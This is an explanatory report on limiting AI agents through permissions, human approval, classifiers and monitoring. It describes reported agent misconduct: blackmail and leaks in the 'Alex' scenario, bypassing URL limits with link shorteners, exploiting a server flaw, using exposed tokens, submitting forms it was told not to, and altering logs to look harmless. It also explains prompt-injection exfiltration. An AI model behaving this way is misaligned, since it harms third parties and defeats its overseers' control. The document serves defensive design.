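Neither list contains a limit on the number of messages. Both companies offer some control over how long access lasts. Microsoft's offline_access permission lets a program keep its access when the user is away, and a deployer can leave it out. Some Gmail permissions work only while the user has an add-on open.

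Deployers can supply the missing limits in their own software. With Gmail, for example, a deployer can give the model a tool that creates drafts but not one that sends them, and can count the drafts. The access token used by the tool still allows sending, so the limit holds only as long as the agent cannot get the token. This is a concern for agents that can run code. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, mentions the "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. The token should therefore be kept on a machine that the agent cannot read. Alternatively, the deployer can give the agent read-only access and have it show its suggested reply in another program, so that an employee can copy it into an email.

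### Alex under four permission sets

The 2025 study gave Alex full access, but the agent could have worked with narrower permissions. The table compares four sets of permissions against three harms. Two of the harms, blackmailing the executive Kyle Johnson and messaging his wife, come from the study's first scenario. The third, leaking blueprints to a rival, comes from the second scenario, in which Alex worked for a military contractor. The example therefore assumes that one agent could reach both Johnson's secret and the blueprints.

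| Permission set | Blackmail of Johnson | Message to his wife | Leak to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Reads everything, sends to company addresses only | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reads everything, writes drafts only | Only if a person sends it | Only if a person sends it | Only if a person sends it |
| Reads only its own queue, sends to anyone | No secret to use | No secret to tell | No blueprints to send |

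A company worried about leaks might first allow the agent to email only company addresses. This would have stopped the message to Johnson's wife, assuming she did not work there, and kept the blueprints from the rival. But it would not protect employees from messages sent within the company. It would not have stopped the blackmail, because Johnson was a colleague, or the email in which Gemini 2.5 Flash told all employees about the affair.

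A shorter list of recipients would work better. If Alex's job was to summarise the company's mail for two managers, it needed to write only to them, and the blackmail would have failed unless Johnson was one of the two. He might well have been, since an agent like this could naturally report to the chief technology officer. The limit also works only if messages stay where the agent sends them. Alex could ask a colleague to pass a file on, and some company addresses automatically forward mail to outside accounts.

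With draft-only access, nothing leaves the mailbox until a person sends it, so the protection depends on who checks the drafts and how carefully. Drafts also stay in the mailbox, where anyone with access can read them. If Johnson shared a mailbox with the agent, he could have found the threat there without anyone sending it.

Restricting Alex to reading its own queue would instead leave it able to write to anyone, but with no damaging information to use. It would never see the emails about the affair or the blueprints unless someone copied them there. It could still plead with Johnson or invent an accusation against him. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that a model can make up a witness statement even without a motive. Any confidential material in the queue would also remain exposed, and a customer-service queue is full of names, addresses and complaints.

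The rival's request would still arrive in the queue, since the rival wrote to Alex. Another compromise is to let an agent reply only to people who have already written to it. That rule would block an email to Johnson's wife but not a leak to the rival. A fixed list of approved addresses would avoid this weakness, but it is of little use to an agent that answers the public.

Limits on volume and time add less in these scenarios, partly because one message is enough to blackmail someone. A cap on recipients per message would still have stopped the email to all employees, and access that expired once Alex had handled the routine mail might have kept it from opening the thread about its shutdown.

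Like Anthropic's recommendations, the table is based on how tools work, not on a test, so it cannot show what an agent would try once its first route was closed. There is some evidence from Anthropic's page-fetching tools, some of which limit the length of the web addresses they accept, partly to block attacks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around this limit with free link-shortening services. Although the models were trying to finish ordinary tasks, a deployer should expect an agent to find the gap in a partial limit.

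### Browsers and web forms

A browser is harder to restrict than a mailbox because it can leak data even if it can only read pages. To load a page, the browser sends the page's address to the site's server, and that address can contain data. Willison (2025) describes how attackers exploit this by placing instructions where the agent will read them. The instructions tell the agent to collect private information, encode it in a web address that leads to the attacker's server, and fetch that address.

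Willison was writing about Anthropic's web-fetch tool for developers. The tool can refuse addresses the model composed itself, which blocks the usual form of this attack. Developers can also restrict it to a list of allowed domains, which he considers much stronger protection if they choose the domains carefully. Either limit makes the agent worse at open-ended research, because it can no longer go wherever a search leads.

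The false homicide tip was a different kind of failure, in which the agent submitted a form on a site it was allowed to visit. A browser tool that can display pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip. Such a block would also stop searches and filters on many sites, which handle them as form submissions. This matters little for an agent that only needs to read articles, but an agent that books travel or files paperwork could not work with it.

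Two further cases in Search Engine Journal's account show why limits should be enforced outside the model. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 mistakenly submitted several forms despite instructions not to. In the other case, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model filled in and submitted the real form. Neither mistake required hostile intent. A tool without a submit function would have prevented the first, and a network rule that allowed only the practice copy's address would have prevented the second.

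Such a rule is an example of blocking outbound traffic by default, which lets a machine connect only to addresses on an approved list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now does this on its computing clusters. The company also asks the outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection out of the test environment.

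Default blocking, if it was working, would have stopped Anthropic's four incidents, because all of them needed an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. Anthropic had done most of its internal security work before July, but that work did not cover the outside partner's environment where the incidents happened. OpenAI's test environment was meant to be sealed, but the models escaped through a software vulnerability that nobody knew about. An office agent that answers mail is much less likely to attempt such an escape than a model with reduced safeguards working on a hacking exercise, so the same network block probably protects an office better than it protected OpenAI.

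A list of approved addresses also does not control what an agent does at those addresses. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands. If the deployer had approved the university's site so that the model could use the tool, the list would not have blocked any of this.

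Anthropic disclosed these cases in October 2026 and tightened the limits on its models' tools at the same time. Engadget quotes a passage saying that the company had "updated the guardrails" on tools such as web fetch "to heavily restrict" what models can do with them. The company also stopped running some public evaluations and moved others to offline versions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

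Anthropic says it tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases and that they stopped every one. This was an easy test because the company already knew what those cases looked like, and it does not show how the tools will handle a new workaround. The published accounts also do not describe the new limits on web fetch in enough detail for a deployer to copy them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, describes the change as a restriction on some types of internet access during testing. Because it applies to Anthropic's own testing, customers who give Claude a browser still have to set their own limits.

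### Passwords, payments and outside agents

People often give an agent access by handing over their own password. This violates least privilege, because the password usually lets the agent do everything its owner can do until the owner changes it. It also makes the agent's actions look like the owner's.

US banks faced this problem in 2026 when customers began giving their login details to AI agents from other companies. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, relaying Reuters, reports that banks find it increasingly hard to tell these agents from people. When a customer has shared the password, a bank cannot simply classify the agent's transactions as unauthorised. The bank's terms may still forbid the arrangement, and Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that a customer's consent does not count as the bank's.

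Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup have restricted or blocked outside agents. The brokerage Charles Schwab is leaning towards read-only access, according to Business Today. An agent could then see balances and past transactions and help a customer plan, but could not move money or trade. The limit works only if the agent connects through a route where the brokerage can enforce it. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has the same access to the website as the customer.

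Read-only access to a bank account prevents an agent from making unwanted transfers, but it doesn't remove the risk to privacy. The agent can still see the customer's finances, and if it also has email or a browser, it can send that information to others. Whether a permission is safe therefore depends on the agent's other tools. Permission to view an account may be reasonable for one agent but unwise for another that can also write to strangers.

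The evidence of harm from outside agents is thin so far. An Axios report relayed by Mint says some agents appeared to act independently of their users, but it does not establish that anyone lost money. Morgan Stanley blocked the agents without having seen a rogue one on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and says it is low. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Business Today notes that an agent could automatically move a customer's idle cash to another institution that pays more interest. A customer could reasonably want that service, but banks rely on those deposits for cheap funding.

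Temporary access is one alternative to a shared password. The bank or employer issues a credential that covers one task and expires soon afterwards, so a copy left in a file or picked up by another program soon stops working. Security engineers contrast this with standing access, which stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data and to its models' underlying files. Short-lived credentials do little to prevent a quick act, such as sending a single threatening email, but they limit what an agent can do if it keeps working after its task should have ended.

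Credentials exposed by other organisations are harder to control. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. The deployer had not issued the tokens, so it could not have made them expire sooner. Blocking direct connections to the map's server would have stopped the model, but the deployer would have had to think of this beforehand or block all connections by default.

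### Separate identities for agents

An agent with its own account does not need anyone's password. Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) took this approach early. Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts*, citing the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, reports that the bank's agents had company logins and human managers, and that the bank planned to give them email accounts. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* adds that BNY did not give the agents broad access to company-wide information. One agent looked for weaknesses in the bank's systems and wrote fixes, which a manager had to approve. Another checked payment instructions.

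Giving an agent a separate identity makes other limits practical. Administrators can attach a recipient rule to the agent's address, withdraw its access without locking out an employee, and see from the records which actions were the agent's. Colleagues who receive its messages can also see that a person did not write them. But a separate identity restricts nothing by itself, and an email account of its own gives the agent a way to reach people. None of this would have stopped Alex from blackmailing Johnson, but it would have prevented Alex from doing so in someone else's name.

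By November 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks had gone further with their own agents in response to the Hugging Face incident, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Some set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had got round their restrictions and whether the same weaknesses existed at the bank.

The banks now limit which systems an agent can reach and which credentials it holds, and some separate agents completely from critical systems. The banks manage agents' access through the programmes they already use for employees. One source said that banks also limit how long an agent can keep working and block its access to passwords and records. Banks have also begun to cap how much work an agent can do, which reduces its cost and the damage it can cause if it goes wrong.

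The time limit is relevant to the hacking incidents that Anthropic investigated, in which the models worked for many hours and kept trying new routes after the first ones failed. An agent that has to stop after an hour has fewer chances to do this. A volume cap would have let through fewer of the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents reportedly sent to the US State Department, but it would not have stopped the single false tip.

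The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources for the specific measures and does not name the banks that adopted each one. Three of the sources said that some of these controls already existed and that banks had tested, strengthened or extended them. No bank had suffered such an incident with its own agents. The report is therefore good evidence of what cautious organisations consider worth doing, but it does not show that the limits have prevented anything. Its sources also disclosed no numbers that another company could adopt, such as how many hours an agent may run.

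### The cost in lost usefulness

Removing a permission that an agent never uses takes only the effort of finding it. The BNY agent that checks payment instructions, for example, does not need to read the personnel files. Limits are harder to set when the same access makes an agent both dangerous and useful. Alex cannot oversee a company's email with access to only one queue, a research agent that can visit only ten approved sites will miss most of the web, and someone must read and send every reply that a draft-only agent writes.

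Narrow access also takes work to maintain. Somebody has to list what the agent needs and update the list whenever the job changes. If the list is too short, the agent fails partway through a task, and the quickest fix is to give it broad access again. Some organisations respond to the risk by using less AI. One of Reuters' sources said that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. None of the organisations described here has published a measure of how much useful work its limits have prevented.

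Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter had seen an AI system connect to something without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it should not have or start an unapproved action.

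Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Many of these organisations therefore rely heavily on the model's own compliance, which failed as a safeguard in the 2025 experiments.

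The survey appears to come from Illumio, a security vendor whose vice-president for industry strategy, Raghu Nandakumara, interprets the results in the article. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies set too few limits. The ranking is also weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because respondents could name only two controls, and many who left out explicit permissions may still use them. Outside containment, which ranked near the top, also limits what an agent can reach.

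Nandakumara's explanation for the gap is still plausible. He says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Companies therefore plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". This is an argument for starting with narrow permissions and adding to them, because employees will ask for access they lack, but few people will ask to have an agent's spare access removed.

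For companies whose agents are already running, he recommends starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would do the most harm, listing the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those. The firm with the complaints mailbox could do this in an afternoon, because its agent only needs to read one mailbox, look up orders and write to customers with an open order. None of this requires access to the directors' mail. Summit Bridge would find this harder, because Alex needs to read all the company's email. The company would have to restrict what Alex can send, or split the job among several agents that each see only part of the mail.

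## Human approval before an action takes effect

Some jobs need access that can do harm. An agent that answers customers, for example, has to send email, and permissions can't block a threatening reply while allowing a helpful one to the same address. Human approval addresses this remaining risk by having the software around the model hold back a specific action until a named person accepts it. Draft-only email is a simple version, because a person has to press "send". A full approval step also covers web forms, payments and deletions, and records who decided what.

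### The approval step in order

Suppose the agent in the complaints mailbox tries to email a courier company with a customer's order record attached. It writes a tool call as usual. A rule outside the model flags the call for approval because the email has an outside address and an attachment, and the software keeps the call from reaching the mail server. The agent can wait or start on the next complaint.

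The software has to block an action until a person approves it, because the agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

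The approval screen should show the actual recipient, the full text and the attachment, copied from the tool call rather than from the agent's summary of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also recommends showing the user's original instruction word for word, so that the approver can compare the action with it without relying on memory.

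An approval must apply only to the specific action approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several designs with scripted attacks and a simulated approver. When an approval did not name the exact action, an attacker could change the details afterwards, use the same approval twice, extend it to a new recipient, or redirect a file link. Each attack worked in all 20 trials. Asking the approver for a one-time code did not stop an attacker from changing the details, because the code contains no information about the action it authorises. All four attacks failed against the paper's own design, which ties the approval to the action's exact effect.

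In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes an imaginary employee, Emily, who asks an AI assistant to get her view access to a dashboard. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only action she has allowed, submitting one request. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and the system accepts a matching request only once. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, it receives the original request's tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same design would stop an email agent from sending an approved message twice or changing the text after approval.

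Approvals should expire because the facts behind them can change. An apology for a missing parcel, approved on Monday, may be wrong by Thursday if the parcel has since arrived. Just before it grants access, Vuppala's system also checks that Emily still works on the account.

The last step is to keep a record of what the approver saw, who decided, when, and what happened next. The agent must not be able to edit this record. In the AISI evaluation described earlier, an agent went back and changed its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Refusals belong in the record too, because the agent may keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another path after a refusal, as their designers intend. If an approver rejects an email to the courier, the agent might try the contact form on the courier's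 website, so the same rule has to cover both tools.

### Who gives the approval

Human approval is no safeguard if the agent can give the approval itself. An agent that operates a browser or a desktop, as Alex did in Anthropic's demonstration, could click the approval button as it would any other. For risky actions, Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a physical device. The approver should also use an account that the agent cannot log in to. Otherwise, an agent that holds an employee's password may be able to approve its own work in the employee's name.

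The approver also has to understand the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains why the company relies on approval more in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Most developers can read the commands Claude Code runs on their computers, but a typical Cowork user could not be expected to judge a line of code that finds and deletes files. Anthropic instead confines Cowork to a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, with access only to folders the user has chosen. Email is easier to judge than code, but an approver who knows nothing about a customer's case may still miss a false statement in a fluent reply.

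The person affected by an action should not be its only approver, because a threat would still reach them, as Alex's would have reached Johnson. Someone who stands to gain from it is also a poor choice. Emily can confirm that she wants access to the dashboard, but a designated approver has to grant it. The affected person can often supply useful facts, such as whether a customer agreed to share their details, and a colleague with no stake in the action can then decide.

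The colleague who approves an agent's actions will sometimes be away. In Vuppala's test, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. The agent was supposed to file a request, but within seconds it tried to change the permissions directly, without being told to. A deployer should therefore name a backup approver and treat silence as a refusal. Under that rule, Alex's message at Summit Bridge would not have been sent, because the chief executive and the rest of the board were unreachable.

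### Choosing what needs approval

A deployer can sort actions by whether they can be undone, whether they reach anyone outside the organisation, and whether they involve sensitive data. An agent can label an email or save a draft without approval because these actions are easy to reverse, but sending an email is not. Whether a deleted email can be recovered depends on whether the mail system keeps deleted messages and for how long. *Let the Agent Do It?* also favours making reversibility part of the decision, because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks.

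Claude Code has a mode that sorts actions in roughly this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the current project, because developers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Another model reviews most other actions, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

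A person would have reviewed the false homicide tip if the agent had needed approval for everything it sent outside the organisation, through web forms as well as email. This rule would not have covered messages to colleagues, such as the one to Johnson, so a deployer may need to extend it to some internal recipients.

Sensitive data is harder to recognise because an agent can copy it into a file that looks harmless. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent may use email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

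Hossain and colleagues address this with software that records which files went into each new file and treats the new file as containing all the data from those files. The software will sometimes raise a false alarm over a file that contains only totals, but it should rarely miss one that contains raw rows.

Approval rules are easier to apply if they refer to facts that software can check, such as whether an email address is outside the company, and not to a general idea of risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real colleagues could easily disagree in the same way.

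### An illustration of review time and missed messages

In a hypothetical case, an agent wants to send 200 messages a day, and an approver spends 20 seconds on each. Reviewing them all would take about 67 minutes a day. If a rule selected a tenth of them for review, the approver would read 20 messages in about 7 minutes.

Twenty seconds is reasonable for a quick check. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short prompt and 39 seconds when people also saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps. At 39 seconds a message, the day's review would take more than two hours. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt.

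Suppose one of the 200 messages is harmful. The approver's catch rate is the share of harmful messages they reject when they review them. If the approver reviews every message, the chance of missing the harmful one is one minus the catch rate. If they review only a tenth, they can catch the harmful message only if it is selected for review. The table compares a selection rule that picks out harmful messages 80% of the time with selecting a tenth of messages at random.

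| Approver's catch rate | Missed if all 200 are reviewed | Missed if a good rule selects 20 | Missed if 20 are chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 91% |
| 70% | 30% | 44% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 99% |

With an excellent approver, the rule saves an hour of review a day but nearly triples the chance of missing a harmful message. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a message could do. With a poor approver, an hour of review is barely better than seven minutes. Reviewing a random sample can help a firm estimate how often its agent writes harmful messages, but it stops very few of them.

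Even a good catch rate leaves a large risk over time. If the agent writes ten harmful messages in a year and the approver has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%.

The table assumes that an approver is as careful with the two-hundredth message as with the first. The evidence suggests otherwise.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's March account of auto mode and its May post on containment both report that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. The May post adds that the more prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

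Most of the requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. They were evidently willing to object when given something substantial to judge, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some system commands run without an approval prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so software should not treat it as a sign of growing trust.

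Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The test may overstate how careless users are, because the testers were not working on their own code and would not have suffered from the damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make its automatic alternative the default.

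If those rates (17% for the first 50 messages and 5% afterwards) applied to the illustration, an approver who read all 200 messages would stop a harmful one about 8% of the time, compared with about 14% for an approver who read only the 20 selected by the good rule. Turan found the same pattern in a simulation in which the reviewer becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the software sent every action for review, and 42% if it sent 64% of them. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it is not independent evidence that people behave this way.

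In other experiments, people caught a much larger share of unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43% when they saw the exact details, and to about 33% when they also saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. It was lowest, at 24%, when the screen showed the combined consequence of those steps, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

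Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The final step, which only reorganised the same facts, may have had no effect, because its margin of error includes zero. Better screens also slightly reduced the share of legitimate requests that people approved, from 92% to 86%.

Neither catch rate can be applied directly to an email agent. The volunteers knew that their job was to judge requests, and half the requests were bad. An office approver might see one harmful message in several months, after approving thousands of good ones, and in that respect is closer to Anthropic's testers. But a threatening email is easier to recognise than a destructive command.

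Yan's experiment, which is closer to everyday office work, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action still approved 40% of those seven.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Without that action, the share falls to about 32%. But more than a third of participants let the agent read private messages, and about a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

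Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They blocked less than the people who reviewed each action individually, yet felt just as much in control. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

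Other studies have found the same false sense of control. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily spotted defects that made a test fail, but often missed defects that produced no error, and stayed confident. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 75.9% of users said they check an AI's work, but only 8.6% noticed the risk in a basic test where an attacker used the agent to deceive them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

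An agent can write a harmful email without triggering an error, so approvers may not know when they have missed one. A firm therefore cannot learn how well its approvers work by asking them. It could follow Anthropic's method and occasionally add to the queue a harmless test message that any attentive approver should reject.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, lets the agent run whatever code that script contains. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the software approve everything automatically.

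A user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, which reduces the number of prompts. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code, where the user can edit the plan before work begins and interrupt later. Plan approval suits work whose steps are easy to undo. But a plan to "answer this week's complaints" does not contain the replies, so approving it cannot replace approving each message that the firm could not take back.

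Tighter limits on what the agent can reach also reduce the number of approval requests. Claude Code produced 84% fewer approval prompts after Anthropic confined it to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it could write only to the user's project folder and had no network access by default. The user no longer had to approve actions that could do little damage.

### Automatic approval as a substitute

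Developers increasingly give the approval decision to another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges each action that the fixed rules have not already allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, where an attacker could hide instructions. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reasons about them.

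If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors in March. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

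In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An email agent could make the same mistake with a vague request to "sort out" a complaint.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers in the August experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review as they practised it would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

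Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each mode for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Limited evidence from outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the same 18 actions and passed all seven unrequested ones to people to decide. The people approved 46% of them, so the weakness was in the human decisions. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of one agent's runs that had an unsafe effect fell from 43% to 5%.

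Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a similar reviewer, reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted. These figures give some indication of convenience, but they do not show how many harmful actions the reviewer misses.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

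Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. It had said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiments suggest that few people stay that careful through a long session, but a trained approver who sees five requests a day might.

The default has since moved away from human approval. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the default on every plan. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps for individuals and teams. But the published error rates come from programming, and none measures how often the classifier would stop a threatening email or a false statement to the police. Until someone measures this, a firm with an email agent has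 little basis for removing the human approver from messages that could seriously hurt someone.

### Whether a person must always be involved

US officials disagreed about human approval at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". He also stressed that agencies must keep personal and law enforcement information from leaving their networks through AI tools. Such leaks cannot be reversed, which is a good reason for a person to decide beforehand.

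Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies facing cutbacks and limited contract support could keep a person involved at every step. He would rather let agents do the work and report back, with minimal permissions and continuous network monitoring. But he said he would not want to give an agent his own access rights, because today's models are not mature enough for that unless an agency has strong risk management and network protections.

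According to The Decoder, Anthropic takes a position close to Rojas's, arguing that requiring manual approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the experiments on people largely support its claim.

The two officials may disagree less than they seem to. Phogat did not say that a person must approve each action, and someone who sets the task, approves the risky steps and can stop the agent is arguably in the loop. Rojas's objection is strongest against reviewing everything. In the illustration, that takes 67 minutes a day for one agent, so an agency with 50 such agents would need about seven full-time employees just to read their messages. Reviewing a tenth of the messages would take less than one full-time employee.

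Reporting back after an action works when the agency can reverse it, such as a wrong label on a file, but comes too late when an email has already disclosed someone's personal details. Leaving aside legal duties of human oversight, an agency with Rojas's staffing could require human approval only for messages containing personal data that leave the agency, and let the agent do reversible work unattended. If its staff cannot read even those messages carefully, it is safer to withhold the agent's permission to send them.

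## Monitoring agents and stopping them

Rudolf Rojas proposed continuous monitoring as an alternative to involving a person at every step. Monitoring can cover far more actions than human approval can, because software reads the actions and people review only those it flags. How much harm it prevents depends largely on whether the software reads an action before or after the agent takes it.

### Live monitors and offline review

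A live monitor is software that checks each of an agent's actions before or while it runs and can block it. Offline review searches stored records for misbehaviour after the agent has acted. If the agent in the complaints mailbox writes a threatening reply to a customer, a live monitor that recognises the threat can block the reply. Offline review might find the threat overnight, after the customer has read it. The firm could then apologise, cut the agent's permissions and check its other replies.

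Offline review is better at finding harm that builds up over many actions. A live monitor has to decide quickly, often about a single tool call, while a later search can compare weeks of activity. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's risk assessment, the company has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and caught several only by looking across many requests. An email agent could similarly ask ten colleagues for one detail each, and no single message would look harmful.

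Live monitors also differ in how much they read. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does not read the agent's reasoning or its tool results. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the tool results. It checks whether the chosen tool fits the request, whether each detail in the call comes from the request or from earlier results, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent chooses the tool that sends money, the call fails the first check.

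On WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, this monitor misjudged 18.7% of the runs that contained a mistaken action, compared with 32.4% for a model simply asked to judge each call. It interrupted 13.0% of the runs in which the agent completed its task, compared with 31.2% for the other model. On a separate set of safety tasks, its error rate on mistaken actions was 2.1%. The difference between the two sets suggests that deployers should test a monitor on their own kind of work before relying on it.

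A monitor that reads tool results can be attacked through them. To confirm that a customer's address came from an earlier email, for example, the monitor has to read that email, which may contain instructions an attacker wrote for it. Anthropic's classifier avoids this risk by not reading tool results, so it can't tell whether the agent found the name of a computing job in a search result or made it up. Separate software scans each tool result before the agent receives it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. An agent that reads mail from strangers probably needs this protection more than one that works only with internal records.

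### Anthropic's August 2026 design

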